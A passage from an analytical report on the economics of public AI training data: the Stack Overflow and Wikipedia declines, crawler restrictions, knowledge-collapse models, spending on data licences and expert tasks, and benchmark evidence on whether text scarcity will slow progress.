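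The eight could split the cost and pay $1.25 million each. A developer that refused would do better, since the other seven would pay $1.43 million each and it would get the data free. Developers would keep having this reason to drop out until only four were paying, at $2.5 million each. If one of those four left, the other three would have to pay $3.33 million each, more than the data is worth to them. Four developers could therefore fund the collection, but each developer would prefer to be among the four that don't pay. A contract under which nobody pays unless all eight do would solve the problem, if all eight rivals could be persuaded to sign it.

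Now suppose one developer values the collection at $12 million because it expects to win customers with it. That developer will buy it for $10 million and keep it private. The other seven developers miss out on $21 million of value, although copying the data for them would cost almost nothing.

This argument fails where a seller can withhold the data from those who don't pay. A company that made the collection could license it to each developer for $2 million and cover its costs with five sales, or sell an exclusive licence to the developer that values it at $12 million. Either way, the data would be produced, but researchers and the public couldn't see it.

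The argument also fails where people have other reasons to write or pay. Wikipedia has more than 65 million articles, around 250,000 volunteer editors and about 8 million donors, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Wikipedia Monetizes AI Access as Big Tech Scales Data Use*. Governments fund statistics and voter guides. Software companies publish manuals because confused customers leave. Google has opened a service that lets AI systems read about 40 million such documents, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*.

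These exceptions cover a lot of useful text. The shortage should be worst on topics that nobody has another reason to write about, such as the side effects of an old, cheap medicine that no company promotes.

### What happened to Stack Overflow

Chatbots may also weaken the sources that people maintain for free. The best-documented case is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares it with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were programming sites for Russia and China, where ChatGPT is officially unavailable. The other two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at. Six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the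 other four sites. The true effect is probably larger, because ChatGPT may have reduced posting on those sites too.

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow were already declining, from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and then fell to 40,000 within six months. The paper equates this drop to more than five years of the earlier decline, but at 7,000 posts a year it is just under three. Novices and experts both posted less, and votes on the remaining posts hardly changed, so ChatGPT was replacing good questions as well as poor ones.

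Later counts make it possible to estimate how much of the decline would have happened anyway. The table compares PPC Land's figures for new questions with two projections that each extend an earlier decline in a straight line.

| Year | Questions asked | If the 2016–2022 decline had continued | If the 2020–2022 decline had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,000 | 1,336,000 | 1,336,000 |
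| 2023 | 789,000 | 1,195,000 | 1,077,000 |
| 2024 | 399,000 | 1,054,000 | 817,000 |
| 2025 | 109,000 | 912,000 | 558,000 |

In 2025, people asked 80% to 88% fewer questions than these projections implied. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used questions about 30 programming languages and estimated a shortfall of about 80% after three years. The earlier decline would still explain about a third of the fall between 2022 and 2025 on the slower projection, and nearly two thirds on the faster one. The slower projection is more believable because the faster one starts from 2020, when the pandemic raised the number of questions.

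Chatbots may not have caused all the rest of the decline. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the site's rules on AI content also disrupted Stack Overflow. Many newcomers had long found the site unfriendly. In a study of 968 posts by new users, cited by PPC Land, 49% met obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained downvotes. These causes are hard to separate from the effect of AI, because chatbots gave people who disliked the site somewhere else to ask. By July 2026, Stack Overflow was receiving 1,442 questions a month, down from 207,204 in March 2014.

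#### Which questions disappeared

Basic questions disappeared fastest. Han and colleagues had a language model sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions fell from about 33% to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but their figures are shares of a rapidly shrinking number of questions. People asked about eight questions in 2025 for every 100 they asked in 2022. If the shares for Python questions hold for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 15 of those 100 to about four of the eight, and basic questions almost disappeared.

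Losing another thousand versions of an easy question does models little harm, because the archive already holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. The loss matters more for new software. If an update next year breaks a popular program, the fix may appear only in private conversations between programmers and chatbots. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that those conversations belong to the company that runs the chatbot. That company can see which of its answers failed, but its rivals and university researchers can't.

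Something similar may be happening on GitHub, where programmers publish and review code. *Coding Alone?* finds that how much programmers produce has become less closely tied to how much they take part in public reviews and comments. Their contacts with new people and other projects declined less than the rest.

### Wikipedia's readers and writers

Wikipedia has lost readers, but there is less evidence that it has lost writers. According to Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) confirms that human readership is falling, mainly because fewer people arrive from search engines, but gives no figure for the decline. Part of the 8% drop could be bots that the foundation used to count as people, because it improved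 its bot detection in March 2025 and June 2026 and each time reclassified some views as automated. It can't recount earlier years by the new method because it discards detailed logs for privacy reasons.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolates the effect of Google's AI summaries on search visits to Wikipedia. Google began showing the summaries by default in the United States in May 2024, before it did so in Germany or France, so the study compared visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to their German and French versions. Visits to the English versions fell by about 5% relative to the others, or around 100 million visits a month, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

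Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the summaries affected only American readers, and the same share holds for search visits, their visits fell by 12% to 14%. The estimate is unsettled. An earlier version of the paper, based on total page views, put the decline at about 15%, and Google objects that the data combines all search engines.

For training data, the number of people who write Wikipedia matters more than the number who read it. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found no significant change in the number of editors for most of the languages it examined, though its data ended in January 2024. The Wikimedia Foundation worries about a delayed effect. It warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, as quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. That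 is plausible, since few people edit an encyclopedia they don't read, but nobody has yet shown how many editors Wikipedia loses when its readership falls.

### Sites that refuse crawlers

Some site owners have responded by trying to keep AI companies out. They can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers (programs that copy web pages) to stay away, and they can forbid copying in their terms of service. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data comes from, measured both in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). In less than a year, site owners had used robots.txt to place new restrictions on about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and in other major collections. Terms of service placed some restriction on nearly 45%.

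These restrictions would hardly affect when developers run short of text overall. If compute grows fivefold a year, losing 5% of the supply brings that date forward by about three weeks, and losing 45% by about nine months. The 45% figure overstates the loss, because some of the terms restrict only certain uses.

Developers may also ignore robots.txt, which is only a request. *Consent in Crisis* notes that several companies have been accused of bypassing it. Refusals can also come too late. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a dataset built from Common Crawl's archive and found that 353,000 robots.txt files from the sites in it named Common Crawl's crawler. Common Crawl respects such requests, so the researchers suspect that the owners added them after it had copied their pages.

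The greater effect is on the kind of text that remains available. News sites and forums restrict crawlers more than most sites do, so the text that developers may freely use becomes older and less varied. A developer that obeys the restrictions will have plenty of text about 2019 but less about this year. If a site also blocks the crawlers that fetch pages to answer users' questions, search can't fill the gap. In the Stanford audit, for example, two of the chatbots hardly ever cited the BBC.

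### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how these losses might lead to further losses. Each person in the model makes a decision that depends on general knowledge, which everyone shares, and on knowledge of their own situation. An investor, for example, needs to know how bonds work and how much risk she can tolerate. When people make an effort to learn, they find out about their own situation and also add a little to general knowledge. They ignore this second benefit when deciding how much effort to make, because it goes mostly to others.

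An AI system that gives good personal advice makes it less worthwhile for people to learn things themselves. They make better decisions today but add less to the general stock of knowledge. As that stock shrinks, their own study becomes less rewarding, so they study even less. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply enough in response, general knowledge eventually disappears, even if each person uses the AI sensibly. Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse.

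A simpler version of the feedback, which isn't in their paper, shows why it matters so much how effort responds to a shrinking stock of knowledge. Suppose a fixed share of general knowledge goes out of date each year, people's effort replaces it, and AI reduces that effort by 30% at any given level of knowledge. If effort doesn't respond to the shrinking stock, the stock settles at 70% of its old level. If each 1% fall in the stock reduces effort by about 0.5%, the stock settles at 49%. At about 0.9% it settles at 3%, and at 1% or more it never settles above zero. When *b*, the percentage fall in effort for each 1% fall in the stock, is below 1, the stock settles at *s*^(1/(1 − *b*)) of its old level, where *s* is 0.7.

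Nobody has measured *b* for the economy as a whole. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse in the original model also depends on how strongly people respond, which summaries often leave out. Evidence from Stack Overflow suggests that people very readily stop asking questions in public once they have an alternative, though they may still be learning.

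Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and don't overlap, so older people can't pass on what they know. Another weakness is that the model treats general knowledge only as a by-product of people solving their own problems, when reporters, scientists and statisticians produce it for a living. A chatbot that tells an investor what to buy doesn't directly take away a statistician's salary. The model therefore fits volunteer forums much better than official statistics.

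In an extension of the model that includes training on synthetic (machine-written) data, this data preserves some general knowledge after human effort has stopped. Knowledge can still collapse to a low level unless synthetic data is a perfect substitute for human learning. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

The policy conclusions are more drastic. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. Capping accuracy would certainly cause errors now, to prevent a collapse that may never happen. On present evidence, paying people to maintain public sources seems a much better option.

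*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a companion paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, offers a milder alternative. In its model, AI systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve what people learn, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

### Where the money goes

AI companies do pay for data, and they pay most for data that stays private.

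#### Licences and access fees

In one recent quarter, the discussion site Reddit earned $549 million from advertising and $36 million from licensing its users' conversations to developers, according to PPC Land. Advertising brought in about 15 times as much as licensing, even though Reddit says its content made up roughly a third of one major model's training set. If chatbots drew away a tenth of Reddit's advertising revenue, its licensing revenue would have to more than double to make up for the loss.

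Stack Overflow is in a weaker position because its contributors' posts are licensed for others to reuse with credit. It still formed a partnership with OpenAI in 2024, which Han and colleagues mention, but a deal for the archive doesn't bring back the people who used to add to it.

The Wikimedia Foundation charges companies for a reliable connection to text that anyone may copy for free. It has agreements with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, and signed one with Google in 2022, but hasn't disclosed the terms, according to MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines*. Bots viewed its pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, and serving that traffic costs money. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said of its donors, "They're not donating in order to subsidize these huge AI companies." Charging for the connection avoids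 much of the public-good problem, because the articles stay free for everyone else.

A smaller site could charge crawlers by the page. If it had 2,000 pages and ten crawlers each paid one cent a page every month, it would receive $200 a month, which might cover its hosting but not a reporter's salary. It would also have to recognise the crawlers, and the Wikimedia Foundation complains that operators keep changing their bots to look like human visitors.

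#### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers for downloading pirated copies of their books. The payment comes to about $3,000 per book (Associated Press, *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude*, 2026), which implies about 500,000 books. A federal judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (The Next Web, *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*), but several appeals have followed (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026).

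The settlement compensates authors for past piracy but gives them little reason to write anything new. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that another judge ruled earlier in the case that companies may train on books they have bought legally. If other courts agree, a developer that buys a $20 copy owes the author nothing more for training on it, so a specialist handbook that interests eight developers would sell eight extra copies.

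Developers won't pay $3,000 per book for most text. A book of 100,000 words contains about 133,000 tokens, so that price is a little over two cents a token. At that rate, 60 trillion tokens of distinct web text would cost about $1.4 trillion.

#### Experts for hire

Developers spend far more on tasks written to order. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade tasks for AI companies. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said annualised revenue had reached $2 billion, double what it was four months earlier. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, dates that figure to June 2026 and puts annualised revenue at $760 million at the end of 2025.

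Annualised revenue projects revenue from a recent period over a full year. Sacra estimates that Mercor actually took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 70% more than in all of 2025. These sums are what customers pay, and a large part goes to the experts (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Figures for its competitors are less reliable. aitrainer.work, a jobs site that relays estimates from private trackers, puts Surge AI's annualised revenue above $1.4 billion in early 2026. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion in June 2025, after which some customers reportedly stopped working with Scale AI, presumably because they didn't want a rival to own their supplier. The price is some evidence of what Meta thought the business was worth, but little evidence of Scale AI's current revenue.

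| Payment | Amount | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's data licences | $36 million in one quarter | The discussions were already public |
| Wikimedia's access deals | Undisclosed | The articles stay free, and the fees help support them |
| Anthropic settlement | $1.5 billion, once | Nothing new |
| Mercor | $2 billion a year at the June 2026 rate | Probably very little |
| Surge AI | Over $1.4 billion a year in early 2026, on weak evidence | Probably very little |

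Mercor's revenue at the June rate is about 14 times Reddit's licensing revenue, so some buyers do have a commercial reason to pay for good data. This is consistent with the example of the eight developers, since a buyer that expects the data to give it an advantage over its rivals will pay well for it and has a strong reason not to publish it.

The public gets some of the benefit from the data developers commission. If a pharmacist writes tasks that teach a model to ask about other medicines before giving advice, everyone who uses the model benefits, and competitors can learn a little from its answers. But outsiders can't check the tasks for mistakes or reuse them to train a model in another language. Developers also publish a small part of what they commission, usually as tests. For instance, the public tasks in OpenAI's GDPval help the company show customers what its models can do.

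### What public money could buy

Large open collections such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia mostly rely on volunteers, donors or non-profit organisations. Wikipedia is much smaller than Common Crawl but far more carefully checked. Neither was designed to find facts that nobody has written down, so spending more on copying the web wouldn't supply them.

Paying people to write ordinary text in bulk would be a poor use of public funds. At ten cents a word, $10 million buys 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens. That would add only about 0.13% to the usable text in a language that has just 100 billion tokens. The same money would achieve much more if spent on scanning existing books and records, or on collecting facts that people often ask about and can't find. Even a short list of every council's current rules could prevent many errors.

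Governments could start with material they have already paid for. If they published every rule with its date and the area it covers, chatbots would be less likely to give the outdated and misapplied rules that Full Fact found in their answers. This would also help people who never use a chatbot.

One objection is that taxpayers would be subsidising very rich companies. In the planning example, a government that spent $10 million would give the eight developers $24 million in benefits. It could recover the cost through a levy of $1.25 million on each, which would also solve the problem of the developer that refuses to pay. If most of the benefit goes to residents, a levy is harder to justify, and using taxes to pay for the collection is as reasonable as using them to pay for a map.

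Shared tests deserve public money too, because a developer has little reason to fund a test that might make its own model look bad. Publishing a whole test can ruin it, because models may learn the answers in training. A funder would have to publish a sample, keep the rest secret, and replace questions regularly. Humanity's Last Exam shows that many experts will contribute to a shared test, but its questions are too obscure to measure everyday errors.

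An everyday test wouldn't be expensive by the industry's standards. If an expert charged a hypothetical $500 to write and check each question, 5,000 questions would cost $2.5 million, less than Mercor's customers spend in half a day at the June rate. Paying 2,000 adults $50 each to answer some of them would add $100,000 and provide the human baseline that most existing tests lack.

### Who is held back

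Weak incentives to produce public data probably don't slow the leading developers much on professional tasks such as programming and law, because those developers can buy expert work, settle with copyright owners, and learn from millions of private conversations. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues expect this advantage to grow, because every question that moves from a public forum to a chatbot leaves less public data for competitors to train on.

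Smaller developers lose more. They can still train on old archives and stronger models' output, but both leave them behind on anything recent. Academic researchers can't tell whether a model improved because of a better method or a better private dataset. People who speak a language with little text online depend on somebody else deciding that their market is worth the expense.

Even the leading developers have little reason to pay for obscure everyday facts. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask chatbots about one council's rule, a right answer is worth ten cents to each of them, and finding out the rule costs $20. Right answers would be worth $100 a year to the public. A developer that serves a quarter of these people and earns a tenth of what its answers are worth would make $2.50 a year from getting the rule right. It won't pay $20 for that, however rich it is, and it has thousands of similar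 facts to consider. The council already knows the rule and could publish it for almost nothing.

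## Will data scarcity slow progress?

A shortage of public text has not visibly slowed frontier models so far. Overall test scores are rising faster than they did before 2024, and the best models recall far more facts without search than they did a year ago. This doesn't rule out a later slowdown, because much recent progress seems to have come from sources other than new text. If a shortage does slow progress, it will probably most affect obscure facts and languages with little text online, where developers also have the least reason to pay for data.

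### Overall scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. In a later analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the rate at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. If that trend continued, the best score would reach about 168 by mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174.

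Progress has stayed close to this line. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), when the line stood at about 165. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November, now top the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), so they should have at least 166 points, which is within the predicted range.

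A slowdown would take a while to show up in the index. The bottom of the predicted range is about 3.5 points below the line, so if progress had halved in September to 7 points a year, the best score would stay within the range for about six months.

More importantly, the index can keep rising while text runs short. Epoch AI notes that progress sped up around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, neither of which needs much new text. Models that don't reason at length improved by only about 6 points a year between 2023 and early 2025. The faster progress since then may have come from a new way of improving models rather than from a plentiful supply of text.

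Progress in models that don't reason at length may have continued at its old pace. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI designed to answer quickly, scored 143.6 in May 2026. The trend for models that don't reason at length would have reached about 143 by then if it had continued after February 2025. This is weak evidence, because it is a single model and OpenAI may have trained it partly on the output of models that do reason.

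### Recall without search

A shortage of text should show up sooner in what models can remember. AA-Omniscience, a test by Jackson and colleagues, measures recall directly, and models take it without web search. The table gives the best accuracy at each date. Gemini 3 Pro's score is from a leaderboard published in April, but the model came out two days after the test.

| Date | Best accuracy | Model |
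|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 39% | Grok 4 |
| 18 November 2025 | 56% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| April 2026 | 57% | GPT-5.5 |
| June 2026 | 65% | Claude Fable 5 |
| September 2026 | 67% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| October 2026, revised test | 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 |

In less than a year, the share of questions that the best model failed to answer correctly fell from 61% to 33%. This drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers had already exhausted the useful text in 2024. If models had also learned everything they could from that text, their recall should have stopped improving.

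The models probably didn't improve by training on the test's questions. Developers could have trained on the tenth that Artificial Analysis has published, but when Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions of the revised test, the average difference was only 0.2 points.

The improvement was very uneven. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5 account for 25 of the 28 points gained by September, and there was almost no progress in the five months between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5. The rise from 57% to 68% also overstates recent progress, because the last point came from testing the same model on a different set of questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which should have lowered Fable 5.1's accuracy, so something else about the test must have changed too.

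Even the two-point gain before that may not reflect more knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 also abstained less. Based on the published rates, the shares of questions answered correctly and incorrectly each rose by about 1.8 percentage points. Fable 5 might have matched those results if it had guessed more often.

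The latest models have probably improved on these figures a little. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on the revised test. If that ranking includes Fable 5.1, both new models are at least 68% accurate.

#### More text or larger models?

A larger model can remember more of the same text, so we can't tell from rising recall how fast models would have improved with more text. Artificial Analysis (2026) finds that size and accuracy on this test are strongly related among open-weight models, and suggests that Fable 5 may be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. Grok 4, the first model to lead the test, was also very large, with 3 trillion parameters according to Elon Musk.

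Ignoring lucky guesses, suppose a model's accuracy is the share of answers its training text contains, multiplied by the share of those it retains. The table shows two hypothetical ways to raise accuracy from 39% to about 67%.

| | Answers in the training text | Share of those remembered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 49% | 39% |
| Same text, larger model | 80% | 84% | 67% |
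| More text, slightly better memory | 96% | 70% | 67% |

The two improved models would have the same leaderboard score, but successors trained on the same text can never exceed 80%, however large they are, while those trained on more text could reach 96%. A developer could therefore be close to the highest score its text allows while its scores are still rising quickly.

Larger models also cost more to run, so recent price cuts are slight evidence against the idea that size is making up for missing text. OpenAI charges 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic cut its price for Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The evidence is only slight because prices also fall when chips and software get more efficient or when companies compete.

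Models can also make fewer errors without remembering more. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on 51% of the AA-Omniscience questions it didn't get right, compared with 92% for its predecessor, and that its accuracy rose only modestly. Most of the increase in its net score came from guessing less.

### What the forecasts depend on

Forecasters disagree about how long rapid progress will last, but few of them base their case mainly on the amount of text.

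In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI considered four limits on the size of training runs: electric power, the supply of chips, data, and the delay in moving information between chips. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chips were more likely than data to prevent a larger one. Data was the most uncertain of the four limits, with estimates ranging from the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens.

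That conclusion depends on counting images and video as well as text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, nearly three times Epoch AI's central estimate of the effective stock of public text. With text alone, developers would run out of data before they ran out of power. Images and video add few facts that nobody has written down, so developers could have enough data to keep building larger models but still lack the data to correct many factual errors.

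Toby Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027, mainly because of cost. Expanding reinforcement learning added little to the cost of training when it was a small part of the total. Using ten times as much makes the whole training run 1.9 times as expensive if reinforcement learning takes 10% of the compute, and 5.5 times if it takes half. Data scarcity matters only indirectly to this argument, because developers would depend less on reinforcement learning if more text still brought large gains cheaply.

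Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the quality of text matters more than the amount. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can) was about a decade away, partly because models can't keep learning from experience as a new employee does. He also complained that most internet text is very poor, and said he would like models to memorise less and look up more. If he is right, a model could become more useful while its score on AA-Omniscience fell.

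Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that AI models are limited by the kind of data they train on rather than the amount. He points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At roughly 2 million bytes a second, the child's eyes have taken in about 10^14 bytes. Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on a similar amount of text (36 trillion tokens at about 4 bytes each). Yet the child understands the physical world in ways that LeCun thinks no amount of text can teach. His argument applies more to robots and common sense than to factual knowledge, since a model that understood physics as well as a child does could still get a drug dose wrong.

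The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects faster progress because AI systems will do more and more AI research. This assumes that a shortage of data won't slow progress, which is fairly reasonable for AI research, since a computer can often measure whether a new training method works, but less reasonable for tenancy law.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, says AI progress until 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate sharply. It says shortages of data or energy could slow progress, while AI-assisted research could speed it up. This wide range fairly reflects the evidence on AI as a whole, but the prospects for particular subjects are easier to judge.

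### Where a shortage would matter

#### Subjects with automatic checks

Progress in mathematics and programming depends more on the supply of good tasks, reliable checks and compute than on the supply of text. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index. It scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167, although it was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall. OpenAI and Anthropic can train on much the same public web, so their models' different strengths probably come mostly from the companies' choice of training tasks and methods.

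Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 and its twin, Mythos 5.2, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that software can check every step. These checks can give a model almost unlimited feedback without any new human text.

#### Expert judgement

Progress is harder where only a skilled person can tell good work from bad. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two top models on Epoch AI's index, so a high overall score does not guarantee good work on such tasks.

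More web text would probably not help much. People publish finished reports, but seldom the rejected drafts or the colleagues' comments that explain what was wrong with them. Developers can pay experts to supply this feedback, but expert time is expensive and is therefore the main limit on this kind of data. If an expert charges $100 an hour and can grade four attempts an hour, grading 10,000 attempts costs $250,000. A computer can test 10,000 short programs for very little.

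Hong's result may also have other causes. An employee knows what their manager wants and what the team tried last month, but a model given only the task lacks that information. A model could do better with it even if its training didn't change.

#### Rare facts

Whether data scarcity limits a model's knowledge of rare facts depends on whether anyone has published them. If an answer is on the open web, a larger model may remember it and a model with search may find it. Fable 5.1 fails to answer 32% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly from memory. Artificial Analysis drew those questions from authoritative sources, so at least some of the failures come from poor recall rather than missing text.

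Search can't entirely replace memory, because choosing the right search terms takes some knowledge. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP", which in AI usually stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that hasn't learned this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

There is already a shortage of data on facts that nobody has published, but it has little to do with the total number of tokens or when they run out.

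#### Recent events

Training data doesn't include this morning's events, so a model's accuracy about the news depends on whether it can find and read a good report. In the Stanford audit of six chatbots, most errors were search failures. Search quality, publishers' permission and the number of reporters therefore limit accuracy. Better search should continue to reduce these errors as long as publishers let chatbots read their pages. If many more news sites block chatbots, accuracy on recent events could fall even as the models improve in other ways.

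#### Languages with little text

A shortage of text most clearly limits progress in languages with little written material. A developer can't solve this by waiting for more compute, because a larger model needs more text and there may be none left to add. Translation and skills learned in other languages help with general knowledge, such as how vaccines work, but much less with local facts that nobody has written about in English.

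The problem also affects widely spoken languages. The chatbots in the Stanford audit did worst in Hindi, often for lack of Hindi sources. A language with a hundredth as much text could also have too little for a model to learn it well, and Zhang and colleagues' work on small models suggests that practice won't make up for this.

### What to watch for

The clearest sign of a data limit would be recall that levels off while scores in mathematics and programming keep rising. If progress on every score slowed at once, a shortage of compute or money would be a better explanation. The table lists other observations that would help distinguish a shortage of text from other limits.

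| Observation | If text is the main limit | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of new open-weight models, compared with older ones of the same size | Stops improving | Keeps improving |
| Recall of a much larger model from the same developer | Barely better than its predecessor's | Clearly better |
| What developers pay for ordinary text | Rises sharply | Stays small beside what they pay for expert tasks |
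| Accuracy in languages with little text | Falls further behind English | Catches up |

The comparison between models of the same size is especially useful because greater size is the main reason recall can rise without more training text. The comparison is imperfect because better training methods can also improve recall. But developers of open-weight models often disclose how many tokens they used, so researchers could check whether the models that improved were also trained on more text.

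Random error should not be much of an obstacle, because with 6,000 questions and an accuracy of 68%, the margin of error is only about 1.2 points either way. Timing is a greater problem. The best AA-Omniscience score rose by one point in the five months to April 2026, and an observer might have concluded that text had run out. Less than two months later, Claude Fable 5 raised the best score by eight points. A flat period is therefore convincing evidence of a data shortage only if it continues after a developer has released a substantially larger model, and developers of closed models rarely disclose their models' sizes.
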